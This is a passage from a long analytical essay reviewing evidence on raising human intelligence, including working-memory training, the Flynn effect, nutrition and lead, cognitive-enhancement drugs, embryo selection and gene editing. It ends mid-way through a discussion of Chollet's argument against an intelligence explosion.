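In 2008, Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that training had apparently produced far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike the ones practised. Their participants practised a task called the dual n-back. At each step, a square appears somewhere on a screen while a voice reads out a letter, and the player has to notice when the position or the letter matches the one from *n* steps earlier. If *n* is 2 and the letters are T, K, T, the third letter is a match. As the player improves, the program raises *n*. According to Hagemann and colleagues, participants trained for about 25 minutes a day over 8 to 19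 days, or eight hours at most. Afterwards, they outscored untrained people on abstract puzzles that looked nothing like the n-back, and the training accounted for 7% of the differences in scores.

The people in the comparison groups had done nothing between the two tests, so their scores showed only how much people gain from taking a test twice. People who come in every day for weeks and believe they are training their brains may also score higher because they try harder on the final test. To measure that effect, researchers need an active control group, which spends the same time on something equally demanding that should not affect reasoning.

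Suppose an idle group gains 3 points between tests, a group that plays a difficult quiz game gains 6, and a group that trains its working memory also gains 6. The training seems to add 3 points compared with the idle group, but it adds nothing compared with the quiz players.

*Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* describes an experiment with both an active and an untrained control group. One group of young adults did 20 sessions of the dual n-back, another did 20 sessions of an attention-tracking task, and a third did no training. Both trained groups became much better at their own task and were still better six months later, but neither improved more than the untrained group on fluid intelligence, mental speed, reading or other tests of working memory. The untrained group rules out the possibility, raised by some defenders of training, that the active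 control task also improved reasoning and so hid a real benefit in this experiment. Expectations also can't fully explain the 2008 result, because this time the dual n-back group didn't outperform even the untrained group. Chance may have contributed to the original finding.

In a 2016 meta-analysis of 145 comparisons, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme also found that working-memory training helped people with other working-memory tasks. It did not convincingly improve reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic when the control group was given an activity too. In 2019, Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses of several kinds of training and found that the benefit to skills unlike those practised fell to zero after adjusting for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results.

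The evidence is mixed on whether training helps only the people who get good at it. In another of Jaeggi's studies, children showed no overall gain in fluid intelligence, but those who had improved most on the training task did better than the rest. *Working memory training shows immediate and long-term effects on cognitive performance* reports no such difference when a different group of children was divided in the same way. Dividing people this way is risky because it undoes the random assignment. The children who improve most at a memory game may be the keenest, who would have tried harder on the puzzles anyway.

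Some studies still find benefits. *Improving fluid intelligence of children through working memory training* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) reported a gain on a standard test of abstract patterns after 20 days of training. But the study trained only 20 children and compared them with 20 who had no training, so it has the same weakness as the original.

### Training older people

The largest trial of cognitive training in healthy older people, ACTIVE, began in 1998. Researchers randomly assigned 2,802 people aged 65 or over to training in memory, reasoning or mental speed, or to a group that got no training and no contact. The training took up to ten sessions over five or six weeks. In speed training, people searched a screen for objects that appeared for less and less time.

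Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, report that 87% of the speed group improved reliably at what they had practised, as did 74% of the reasoning group and 26% of the memory group. The speed and reasoning gains lasted ten years, which is impressive for such a short course, but they were gains in the trained skills. Gross, Rebok and Boot (2019), in *NOVEL FINDINGS TWO DECADES FOLLOWING COGNITIVE TRAINING*, acknowledge that cognitive training usually improves neither untrained abilities nor everyday functioning.

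Coe and colleagues also used insurance records to see which of 2,021 participants had received a dementia diagnosis over 20 years. Almost half of the no-contact group had. The rate of new diagnoses was 25% lower (95% confidence interval 5% to 41%) among people who had speed training and at least one later booster session. Speed training without boosters made no difference, and memory and reasoning training had no significant effect.

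Attention from the trainers, a possible problem in the n-back studies, probably doesn't explain the benefit here. The controls had no contact with the trainers, but the memory and reasoning groups got just as much attention and showed no clear benefit. A more serious concern is that the researchers offered boosters only to people who had completed at least eight of the first ten sessions, and such people may be healthier or more organised than average. The fairest comparison is between those who got boosters and those who qualified but were randomly assigned not to get them. In that comparison, the reduction was 19%, with a confidence interval from a 34% reduction to none.

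If the result holds up, it could matter a great deal for public health. But delaying dementia preserves abilities that people already have, much as thyroid treatment restores them, so it would not be an upgrade.

### A century of rising scores

The gains over the twentieth century were much larger than anything training has produced. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* combines 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost four million people tested between 1909 and 2013. Average scores rose by 0.28 points a year, or about 29 points over the period. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it systematically in the 1980s. Scores on fluid tests rose fastest, at 0.41 points a year, and scores on crystallised tests slowest, at 0.21. The spread of schooling might have been expected to do more for vocabulary and general knowledge than for puzzles about shapes.

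The rise is nearly twice the threshold for a substantial upgrade. But taken literally, it means that the average person in 1909 would score about 71 by 2013 standards, close to the level at which psychologists begin to consider diagnosing intellectual disability, and below 60 on fluid tests. Such low averages are hard to believe of a population that built the first aeroplanes and ran the railways.

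*Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* discusses why the world still has so many serious problems if people have gained 30 IQ points. Among other explanations, it suggests that the problems have grown faster than the scores, or that solutions depend more on leaders than on the average citizen. Either could be true, so unsolved problems are weak evidence against a real rise in intelligence. The low scores that the trend implies for people in 1909 are better evidence against it.

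In some countries, scores have since stopped rising or begun to fall. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found declines in seven European countries and an analysis that found them in 13 countries across Africa, Europe and the Americas. Norway has especially good data because almost every young man took the same test for military service. Average scores there rose among men born between 1962 and 1975 and fell among those born later.

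Some researchers feared that the fall was genetic. If people with lower ability had more children, they argued, average ability would slowly decline, and better schools and health care might have hidden this for decades. In *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019), Bratsberg and Rogeberg explain how they tested this idea by comparing brothers. A genetic decline of this kind would show up between families but not between full brothers, since a boy born in 1985 does not inherit worse genes than his brother born in 1977.

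Comparing brothers' scores can mislead, because younger brothers usually score a little lower than older ones whatever year they were born, and the brothers of very high scorers tend to be closer to average. Towards the end of the period, more men had no score, and those men tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the raw figures understated the decline. After Bratsberg and Rogeberg adjusted for these effects, the rise and fall within families matched the rise and fall between them. They also found that men with low scores had fewer children than other men, the opposite of what the genetic explanation requires.

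Something in the environment must therefore have caused both the rise and the fall. It could have changed more than skills, since nutrition, for example, can affect how the brain develops. But the gains were reversible within a generation, which is easier to explain if the tests measure skills that come into and go out of use.

### When the same score means different things

Suppose a test has 15 word problems and 5 questions about flow charts. In 1950, few pupils have seen a flow chart, and the average pupil gets 9 word problems and 1 flow chart question right. By 2000, flow charts are in every textbook, and the average pupil still gets 9 word problems right but now gets 4 flow chart questions right. The average mark has risen from 10 to 13, which is 15 IQ points if the standard deviation is 3 marks. Yet the pupils may be no better at reasoning than before, only more familiar with one kind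 of question.

Psychologists check for this by testing for measurement invariance, which means that two people with equal ability have the same expected score on each part of a test, whenever they were born. In this example, a pupil from 1950 and a pupil from 2000 who are equally good at word problems have very different chances of answering the flow chart questions correctly, so measurement invariance does not hold.

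The usual model for a set of tests is

score on test *j* = τ*ⱼ* + λ*ⱼ* × ability + error

Here τ*ⱼ* reflects how easy test *j* is, and λ*ⱼ* reflects how strongly its scores depend on ability. If both stay the same from one generation to the next, a rise in ability must raise the average score on each test in proportion to λ*ⱼ*. For example, if ability rises by 10 points, the average should rise by 8 points on a test with a λ of 0.8 and by 5 on a test with a λ of 0.5. If the average instead stays the same on the first test and rises by 12 on the second, something besides ability has changed.

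In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues applied this method to five intelligence tests and concluded that invariance did not hold. The Norwegian scores have the same problem. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) examined the three parts of the military test, which has not changed since 1954. The rise until 1993 came mainly from figure-pattern puzzles, and the later fall mainly from word comprehension and numerical reasoning. They concluded that neither the rise nor the fall reflected a change in general ability.

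When a test fails invariance, its scores can't show whether ability rose or stayed the same. The flow-chart example assumes that the word problems were equally hard in both years. If some of their words had become old-fashioned by 2000, pupils who still got 9 right might have been better at reasoning than pupils in 1950. This could easily happen in Norway. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* cites researchers who blame the falling scores there partly on outdated vocabulary questions and on people's habit of using digital tools for calculations. Helland-Riise, Norrøne and Andersson (2024) also found, in *Large-Scale Item-Level Analysis of the Figural Matrices Test*, that the pattern puzzles measure ability poorly near the top of the scale.

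Sometimes a test measures the same ability in the same way across years, which makes a change in scores easier to interpret. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, studied 19,474 secondary school students using pattern puzzles that met this condition. Scores fell by about 5 IQ points in ten years. This was probably a real decline in that kind of reasoning, but one kind of puzzle can't show that general ability declined.

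Other recent work suggests that abilities change independently. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect* covers more than 3,000 changes in test scores between 1909 and 2025, with some abilities falling by as much as 0.11 points a year and others rising by up to 0.30. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the tests became less correlated with one another, perhaps because people had become more specialised. SHARE-ERIC's *Europe's older adults are getting smarter each generation* describes a 2026 study of ageing Europeans, whose gains did not seem to reflect a rise in *g*. Despite its title, the article concludes that they got better at specific things, probably because their surroundings required it.

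### Whether the gains count as intelligence

Flynn thought people expected too much of *g*. He compared intelligence to the decathlon. At any one time, athletes who are good at one event tend to be good at the others, so a general factor appears. But if sprinting became fashionable, athletes might run much faster than their grandparents did without throwing the discus any further. Nobody would call the faster times an illusion just because the general factor had not changed. *Enhancing Intelligence* presents his framework, which treats brains, differences between individuals and social trends as separate levels. The paper also says the Flynn effect "indisputably" shows that intelligence responds to the environment.

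Flynn's argument is partly convincing, because people who can reason about unfamiliar patterns have a real skill, however they acquired it. But "indisputably" is too strong for intelligence as a whole, because so many of the tests don't measure the same thing in different generations. Faster sprinting could also come from better training, which counts as optimisation in this debate.

Education researchers have made a similar case. *Inequality, Education, Workforce Preparedness, and Complex Problem Solving* calls the idea that general ability can't change a "myth". As the article says, the environment still has plenty of room to matter despite how well childhood scores predict scores in old age, which defenders of that idea often cite. Even a perfect correlation would leave room, because if everybody gained 20 points, the order would stay the same. But the article's positive evidence is the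 gains from schooling and the Flynn effect, and the meaning of those gains is in dispute. They may not be two separate pieces of evidence, either. Ritchie told Education Week (2018) that schooling was a plausible cause of part of the Flynn effect, and Ritchie and colleagues note that both seem to raise scores without raising *g*.

Haier, the best-known sceptic, thinks IQ scores can't prove that intelligence has increased, because they only rank people. He thinks a convincing demonstration would need a scale with a true zero. He also asks what training would have accomplished if everyone took it and ended up in the same order as before.

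The last point is weak. If everybody could suddenly solve problems that had been beyond them, the world would change even though their ranking might not. The demand for a true zero also seems too strict. The Celsius scale has no true zero, yet a thermometer can show that a patient's temperature has risen. A true zero also wouldn't be enough to show that intelligence had risen, because digit span has one and Faloon's gains still came from a method.

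Haier makes a stronger case when he suggests measuring basic processes, such as how many milliseconds a simple decision takes or how much a person can hold in mind. These are harder to improve with a clever strategy, though Faloon's case shows it is possible. So far the results mostly support Haier. Education had no link with reaction time in the Scottish cohort, and he cites a trial in which n-back training improved neither working-memory capacity nor perceptual speed. The main exception is the gain in working memory among American schoolchildren, but they were at most 11 years old, so the results don't show whether they will have larger working memories as adults or have only developed earlier.

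## Attempts to change the human brain itself

Unlike schooling and practice, which act on a brain through what they teach it, nutrients, drugs, electric currents and genes act directly on the tissue, so any lasting gain from them would count as a change in the architecture by Pylyshyn's test. Haier thought neuroscience might one day find a treatment that worked, but so far the most reliable gains have come from supplying something a brain lacked or keeping a poison out of it.

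### Iodine and lead

The thyroid gland needs iodine to make the hormones that a growing brain needs to develop normally. *Iodine and Mental Development of Children 5 Years Old and Under* cites three meta-analyses that put iodine-deficient populations between 8 and 13.5 IQ points below well-supplied ones. Many of the underlying studies compared villages that had enough iodine with villages that did not, and such villages may also differ in wealth, schools and diet. Randomised trials avoid this problem, but the review found only two in young children. Together they showed an effect of 0.48 standard deviations, or about 7 IQ points. The review originally reported 0.68, but Bougma, Aboud and colleagues (2014) explained in *Correction* that they had used a standard error instead of a standard deviation. An effect size is a difference divided by a standard deviation, and a standard error is smaller,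 so the mistake inflated the effect by about 40%.

People who are only slightly short of iodine may gain little from extra iodine. *Iodine status and supplementation in pregnancy* describes trials in mildly to moderately deficient pregnant women as inconclusive. *Diet and the Developing Brain* covers four studies of deficient teenagers. Three reported gains in nonverbal IQ, though at least one of those had serious flaws. The fourth hardly raised its participants' iodine levels and found no gain. Working memory did not improve in any of the four.

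The largest estimate comes from the United States, where companies began selling iodised salt in 1924. The economists James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil compared men from regions with more and less natural iodine. They had no IQ scores, so they used each recruit's branch of the wartime army as a stand-in. They estimated that iodised salt had raised the IQ of the most deficient quarter of the population by about 15 points. The method is indirect, and the figure could be well off. Even if it is right, the salt repaired a deficiency, giving these people only what people in iodine-rich regions already had.

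Lead damages the brain partly by replacing calcium in nerve cells, which disrupts the signals between them. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* pooled seven studies that followed 1,333 children from birth or infancy until they were between 5 and 10. After adjusting for other differences between the children, the researchers found that IQ fell by 6.9 points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 30 micrograms per decilitre. More than half of that loss, 3.9 points, occurred between 2.4 and 10. On the curve they fitted, the expected loss is about 2.7 × ln(higher level ÷ lower level), or about 1.9 points each time blood lead doubles.

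American children under six averaged about 15 micrograms in the late 1970s, when much of the country's petrol still contained lead. On this curve, a fall from 15 to 2.4 would add about 5 points per child. But these studies only observed children, and poverty that the adjustments missed may explain some of the apparent harm. In a randomised trial, Walter Rogan and colleagues gave 780 American toddlers either a drug that draws lead out of the body or a placebo. The drug lowered their lead levels for some months but did not raise their test scores. The damage may already have been permanent, or lead may matter somewhat less than the pooled studies suggest.

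Lead also shows why a population's average is a poor guide to normal health. In 1978, a child with almost no lead in their blood might have scored above average just because nearly everyone else had absorbed some. Unleaded petrol and iodised salt are probably the closest humans have come to deliberately improving brains on a large scale, but both only prevent or repair damage.

### Drugs for healthy people

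Some students and office workers take methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) or modafinil in the hope of thinking better. Both drugs affect dopamine, one of the chemicals that nerve cells release to signal to one another and then take back up. Methylphenidate, a treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), blocks the molecule that takes up dopamine, so the signal lasts longer. Modafinil, which doctors prescribe for excessive sleepiness, also slows the uptake of dopamine, but it affects several other chemicals too, and how it works is less clear.

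The benefits for healthy people seem to be small. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites a meta-analysis of methylphenidate trials that found some improvement in memory but none in attention or executive function. According to *The impact of neuroscience on society*, the drug mainly helps people recall things some time after learning them, which suggests it helps the brain store memories. In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues combined a larger set of trials and estimated the average effect of a dose at 0.21 standard deviations for methylphenidate and 0.12 for modafinil. On an IQ scale, these effects would be about 3 and 2 points, and they would last only until the drug wore off.

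Most of these trials used short, simple tests. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a harder task, the knapsack problem, in which a person sees ten or twelve items, each with a weight and a value, and has to find the most valuable set that the knapsack can carry. Taking the items with the most value per kilogram first often fails. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms, one item weighs 6 kilograms and is worth 9, and two others each weigh 5 kilograms and are worth 7. The first item has the most value per kilogram, but taking it leaves no room for another, so the total is 9, while the other two together are worth 14.

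Forty healthy adults attended four sessions at least a week apart. At each one, they took a capsule of methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine (another stimulant) or a placebo, without knowing which, and then attempted eight knapsack problems twice each. On methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt than they did with the placebo, and made about six more moves (putting an item in or taking one out). They spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo.

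The extra effort did not help. Participants found the best solution about half the time with or without a drug, and across the three drugs the value of what they packed was slightly lower. Each move added less value, and their first full knapsack had less in common with the best one, so they seem to have searched less systematically. The increase in effort with modafinil was small enough that it could have been due to chance, but the fall in quality was clear with all three drugs.

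Participants whose moves were most productive on the placebo tended to fall below average on a drug, while those whose moves were least productive tended to rise above it. This reversal needs to be replicated, since it comes from forty people who took one fairly high dose of each drug. People who take a drug regularly might also learn to use it better. But the experiment suggests a reason to be careful with the small gains in other trials. A drug that makes people keep going will raise their scores on any test where they would normally have given up early, even if it doesn't help them solve anything they couldn't have solved by trying harder.

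Modafinil is more useful to people who have missed a night's sleep, but then it is making up for a deficit, like iodine.

### Currents and implants

Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp, which makes the brain cells underneath more excitable. Anyone can buy a device or build one at home. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment by Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh in which stimulating one area of the brain helped people learn numerical material but made what they had learned less automatic. Stimulating a different area had the opposite effects. In both cases, testing only the skill that improved would have shown an enhancement and missed the impairment.

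In 2015, Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of single sessions of transcranial direct current stimulation in healthy people and found no reliable effect on thinking. Other researchers objected to how the team grouped the studies, and repeated sessions might do more. Still, if the treatment raised general ability by about 15 IQ points, the effect should be easier to detect.

Brain implants have achieved more, but in patients. They have let paralysed people move a cursor or turn attempted speech into words. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues tested a memory implant in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. They recorded the brain activity that accompanied successful remembering, used it to design a pattern of stimulation, and delivered that pattern while the patients were learning something new. Recall improved by roughly a third. Epilepsy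 often harms memory, so this implant may also have been restoring a damaged ability. As of late 2026, no published trial appears to have raised general ability in healthy adults with stimulation or an implant.

An implant that let a healthy person search the internet by thought would mostly give them quicker access to a tool, and someone with a keyboard and slightly more time might do just as well.

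### Why evolution has not done it already

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg propose a general test for enhancements, called the evolutionary optimality challenge. For any proposed enhancement, they ask why humans have not already evolved to have it. For example, if a little more dopamine made people think better without any drawback, people whose genes gave them more of it should have left more descendants, and by now everyone would have it. Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of answer. If nobody can think of a good one, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback.

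Circumstances may have changed since humans evolved. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and in newborns it uses around 60%. When food was scarce, a brain that needed more energy could have caused a child to starve, but most parents in rich countries could now easily provide the extra food. Birth also limited the size of a baby's head more strictly before surgeons could perform caesareans safely.

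People may also want something that evolution does not favour, such as contraception. Greater mathematical ability might be another example, if it made life better without leading to more surviving children. Bostrom and Sandberg add that anyone who defends an enhancement on these grounds should be able to say how it would reduce reproduction, and should be willing to accept that effect. Otherwise the drawback could turn out to be a serious illness.

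Or evolution may have been unable to make the change. It could not have grown silicon chips in the brain, however useful they would have been. It can also get stuck. A smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so natural selection can't remove the appendix in small steps, even though people would be better off without one. Evolution is also slow. A mutation that improves fitness by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from one person in ten thousand to half the population.

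For methylphenidate, the best answer is that circumstances have changed. A hunter-gatherer who concentrated too hard might have missed a predator, while a student in a library loses little by ignoring everything but the page. People may therefore be more easily distracted than is ideal for modern work. The other answers are weaker, because evolution could have adjusted dopamine, which genes already control, and it is unclear why better concentration would lead to fewer children today.

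Methylphenidate therefore passes the challenge, but Bowman and colleagues' participants solved knapsack problems no better with it. Bostrom and Sandberg allow for this, because passing removes only one reason to expect failure. The challenge may also be too easy to pass, since most people can invent an explanation based on life on the savannah. It is more useful as a warning about drugs such as modafinil, which reduces sleep. People no longer need to save the energy that sleep saves, but sleep has other functions that scientists understand poorly.

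### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection partly avoids the challenge, because it chooses among combinations of genes that the parents could have passed on anyway. In IVF, doctors usually fertilise several eggs and transfer the embryo that looks healthiest. A company can now read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score for IQ, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score.

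It is possible to work out how much they should expect to gain. Let r² be the share of IQ differences in the population that the score directly predicts. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so the part the score predicts has a variance of r² × 15². Only about half of this genetic variance occurs among the children of one couple, which makes the standard deviation among their embryos 15 × √(r²/2). The best of several random draws from a bell curve lies some way above the average: 1.16 standard deviations for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. This gives

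expected gain = (expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws) × 15 × √(r²/2)

With ten embryos and an r² of 0.10, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × 0.22, or about 5 points over an embryo chosen at random. Using twenty embryos adds only about one more point.

Choosing r² is harder. Lin and Plomin (2025), in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'*, combined public data into a score that predicted 12% of the differences in general ability among young British adults. Much of that doesn't help in choosing an embryo, because the score partly reflects the homes people grow up in. Parents with high scores may also provide more books and live near better schools. Siblings share a home, so a score can predict differences between them only through the direct effect of their genes. *Genetic associations between non-cognitive skills and academic achievement over development*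 reports that a cognitive score's link with school achievement was over a third weaker within families. If the same is true of general ability, r² is multiplied by (2/3)², falling from 12% to about 5%, and the best of ten embryos gains just under 4 points.

In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev simulated the gain and got a similar figure, 3.5 IQ points with public scores. With a perfected score of this type, which Gusev assumed could directly predict at most 14% of the variance, the gain would be 6 points. Gusev notes that a person's IQ score typically changes by 8 points when they retake the test a month later, so parents would struggle to notice a gain of 6 points, though it would still be real.

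Commercial scores seem to do better. In British sibling pairs, one such score directly predicted about 13% of the differences on a short reasoning test. Correcting for the short test's unreliability raises the figure to about 20%, which would give a gain of about 7 points. The correction makes sense because parents care about ability, not performance on a thirteen-question test, but it assumes that the test measures only general ability and noise. The developers have kept part of their method secret, so outsiders can't fully check the result.

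Older estimates differ mainly because they assume different values of r². In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) calculated a gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos, which corresponds to a score that predicts half of the variation in IQ. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives an upper bound of 9 points if common variants explain 33% of the variation. Using the scores available in 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues expected a gain of about 2.5 points. They also tested the method on height in 28 large families whose children had grown up. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only 7 of the families, and in 5 that child was shorter than the family's average.

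| Basis for r² | r² | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public scores | 0.05 | 2.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Illustration above | 0.10 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Commercial score, as measured | 0.13 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| Commercial score, corrected | 0.20 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| All common variants | 0.33 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 0.50 | 8.7 | 11.5 |

Many couples would probably have fewer than five healthy embryos. Most scores also come from studies of people with European ancestry and predict less well for everyone else.

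Several companies now sell these predictions. Orchid calculates only health risks, while Herasight also predicts IQ, according to Michigan Public (2026). Heliospect advertises a gain of more than six IQ points, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics* (2026). If that means choosing the best of ten embryos, the predictor needs an r² of at least 0.135, which is plausible for the best private scores but not for public ones.

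In November 2026, Nucleus Genomics was projecting a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If this is the gap between the highest and lowest embryos, choosing the highest would gain about 7 points over choosing at random, because a random embryo should on average fall about midway between the two. Even that gain would require a predictor with an r² of about 0.19.

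These figures are all predictions, since nobody has followed children selected for IQ into adulthood. The University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?* predicts a gain of a few IQ points at most and calls the predictions extremely uncertain. The uncertainty is greatest for individual families. Siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, so the difference between two siblings has a standard deviation of about 15 points. An embryo with an expected advantage of 5 points would therefore outscore a randomly chosen sibling only about 63% of the time.

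Selecting for one trait can also change others. Gusev cites evidence that variants associated with higher IQ overlap with those for autism (a genetic correlation of 0.21) and with those for lower conscientiousness (0.25). In Gusev's simulation, choosing the best of ten embryos for educational attainment multiplied the risk of bipolar disorder by about 1.4. A risk of 1% would become 1.4%. Some parents might accept that increase if they were told about it. The commercial score tested on British siblings showed no harmful link with autistic traits in American children, so the side effects may depend on the score.

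Even with the corrected commercial score, a 15-point gain would take more than 700 embryos from one couple. Shulman and Bostrom thought that scientists might eventually supply that many by making eggs and sperm from stem cells, and that gains could accumulate over several generations, each of which takes decades. Without that technology, they expected "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over fifty years. Selection changes which child is born, so it produces a successor rather than making an existing person more intelligent, and the parents could have had a child with the same brain by chance.

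### Editing many genes at once

Gene editing could in principle give a child variants that neither parent has, but it is still only a proposal for raising intelligence. The main difficulty is that each variant has such a small effect. Lin and Plomin report that the largest known effects of common variants account for less than 0.05% of the differences in intelligence between people. If half of all copies of a gene carry a variant, and each copy adds *a* IQ points, the variant produces a variance of *a*²/2. Setting this equal to 0.05% of the total variance in IQ, which is 15², gives *a* ≈ 0.47. One edit would therefore add less than half a point, and a gain of 15 points would take at least 32 edits even if every variant had the largest known effect. Most variants have much smaller effects, so the real number would probably be in the hundreds.

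Scientists also don't know which variants to edit. Children inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a variant can predict IQ merely because it is close to another that affects IQ. Such a variant is good enough for choosing between embryos, but editing it would not affect IQ. Editing can also alter the wrong part of the genome or change only some of the embryo's cells. If each edit had a 1% chance of causing serious damage, an embryo with 100 edits would have only a 37% chance of avoiding it.

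Animal breeding gives some reason to think large gains are possible. Chickens bred for meat now grow about four times as fast as those of the 1950s, far outside the range of the original population. They also have more leg and heart problems. Breeders made these changes over many generations and could discard the failures, whereas gene editing would make hundreds of changes in one step. The estimated effects of genetic variants come from people with ordinary mixtures of them, and nobody knows whether those effects would still add up in someone who had nearly all the favourable ones.

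The evolutionary optimality challenge is a more serious obstacle here than it was for selection. Bostrom and Sandberg mention the APOE ε4 variant, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but also reduces childhood diarrhoea and may protect cognitive development in children. Removing it might still be worthwhile in a country with clean water. Anyone changing hundreds of variants would have to judge whether each change was worthwhile, and for most of them nobody could.

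Many people object to the idea on ethical grounds. Neither the child nor the descendants who would inherit the changes can consent. When He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited twin girls to resist HIV, scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. The Center for Genetics and Society already regards selecting embryos for intelligence as a soft form of eugenics. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, worries that some families are buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Supporters can reply that rich parents already buy advantages such as private schooling, but unlike a bad choice of school, a bad edit in every cell of a child's body couldn't be reversed.

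A trial would also take years to produce useful evidence, because test scores in infancy are a poor guide to adult ability. Researchers would need many edited children, since one clever child would prove very little when siblings often differ by more than 10 IQ points anyway.

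## Whether the brain is what limits human capability

Humans went from stone tools to spacecraft without any proven way to improve a healthy brain. Yudkowsky concludes that an unchanged brain can achieve a great deal as knowledge grows, and that a mind that could also improve itself would achieve much more. Chollet concludes that the brain was not what limited people. The physicist David Deutsch thinks a human mind can already understand anything that any mind can, so only its speed and memory are left to improve. All three views rest on premises that can be at least partly checked.

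### How constant the human brain has been

Yudkowsky's argument requires that brains stayed roughly the same for ten thousand years while knowledge grew. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence, which belongs to an individual and has changed little, from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems using things like tools.

Ancient DNA casts doubt on the premise that evolution has done little to humans in the last few hundred generations. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, studied DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 modern people. They found 479 places in the genome where natural selection had almost certainly favoured one variant over another. That period had seemed too short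 for much evolution, and Zimmer (2026), in *Nature Is Still Molding Human Genes, Study Finds*, describes a common view that culture must have overwhelmed biology by now.

Migration makes such tests difficult. When farmers moved into Europe, they changed how common many variants were there, even variants that did nothing to help anyone survive. Akbari and colleagues therefore tested whether the date when a person lived helped to predict each variant's frequency after accounting for how closely that person was related to everyone else in the sample. A genetic score for height seemed to change dramatically over time, but after this correction the trend could easily have been chance.

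The score for intelligence tests passed, and it rose by 0.74 standard deviations over ten thousand years. These are standard deviations of the score, not of intelligence, so the rise is smaller than it sounds. If a score predicts 12% of the differences in IQ, as Lin and Plomin's did, one standard deviation of it corresponds to √0.12 × 15, or about 5 IQ points, and a rise of 0.74 corresponds to about 4 points. The real change could be larger because the score leaves out many relevant variants. If all common variants together explain 33% of the differences and all shifted in step, the total would be 0.33/0.12 times as large, or between 10 and 11 points.

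Nobody knows whether people became better at reasoning. The score is based on people who went to school in modern societies, and Akbari and colleagues point out that societies without writing had no intelligence tests. Many of the same variants are also linked to a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism. The researchers found no sign of selection on brain volume. The trend in a related score, for years of schooling, held up when they used effects measured in East Asians, who don't share the migration history of ancient Europe. It also appeared, though more weakly, with effects measured within families.

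Two other studies of ancient DNA had mixed results. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* reports that a score for general cognition rose across 3,244 ancient West Eurasians, while a score for variants linked to language stayed flat. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* found that cognition-related scores stagnated or declined slightly before farming began, and cautions that the underlying measures reflect Western schooling.

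So "constant" is too strong, and "nearly constant" is probably about right. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the anthropologist John Hawks welcomes the ancient DNA as support for his long-held view that human evolution has sped up. But most of the rise in the intelligence score happened more than 2,000 years ago, too early to explain modern technology such as steam engines, vaccines and spacecraft, which all came in the last three centuries. In Iceland, selection over the past century has pushed the score for schooling down. Even a rise of 10 points would not count as an upgrade, because nobody brought it about on purpose.

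The brain may have been limiting human capability even though it stayed nearly constant while that capability grew. Similarly, a runner whose times improve for years because of better shoes and tracks may still be running as fast as their lungs allow.

### Chollet's case against better brains

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argued that intelligence only makes sense relative to a situation. Most of what people call human intelligence, he thought, is in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. Civilisation already uses these tools to make better tools, and in his view its progress has been steady, not explosive. He expected that a better brain would improve only one part of this large system, and that another part would soon limit it.

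His first premise draws on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky answers with coin tosses in the reply that MIRI published. One way to predict a coin is to say every time that the chance of heads is 73%. This is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and poor for most others. Another is Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of heads, after *M* heads and *N* tails, at

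(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

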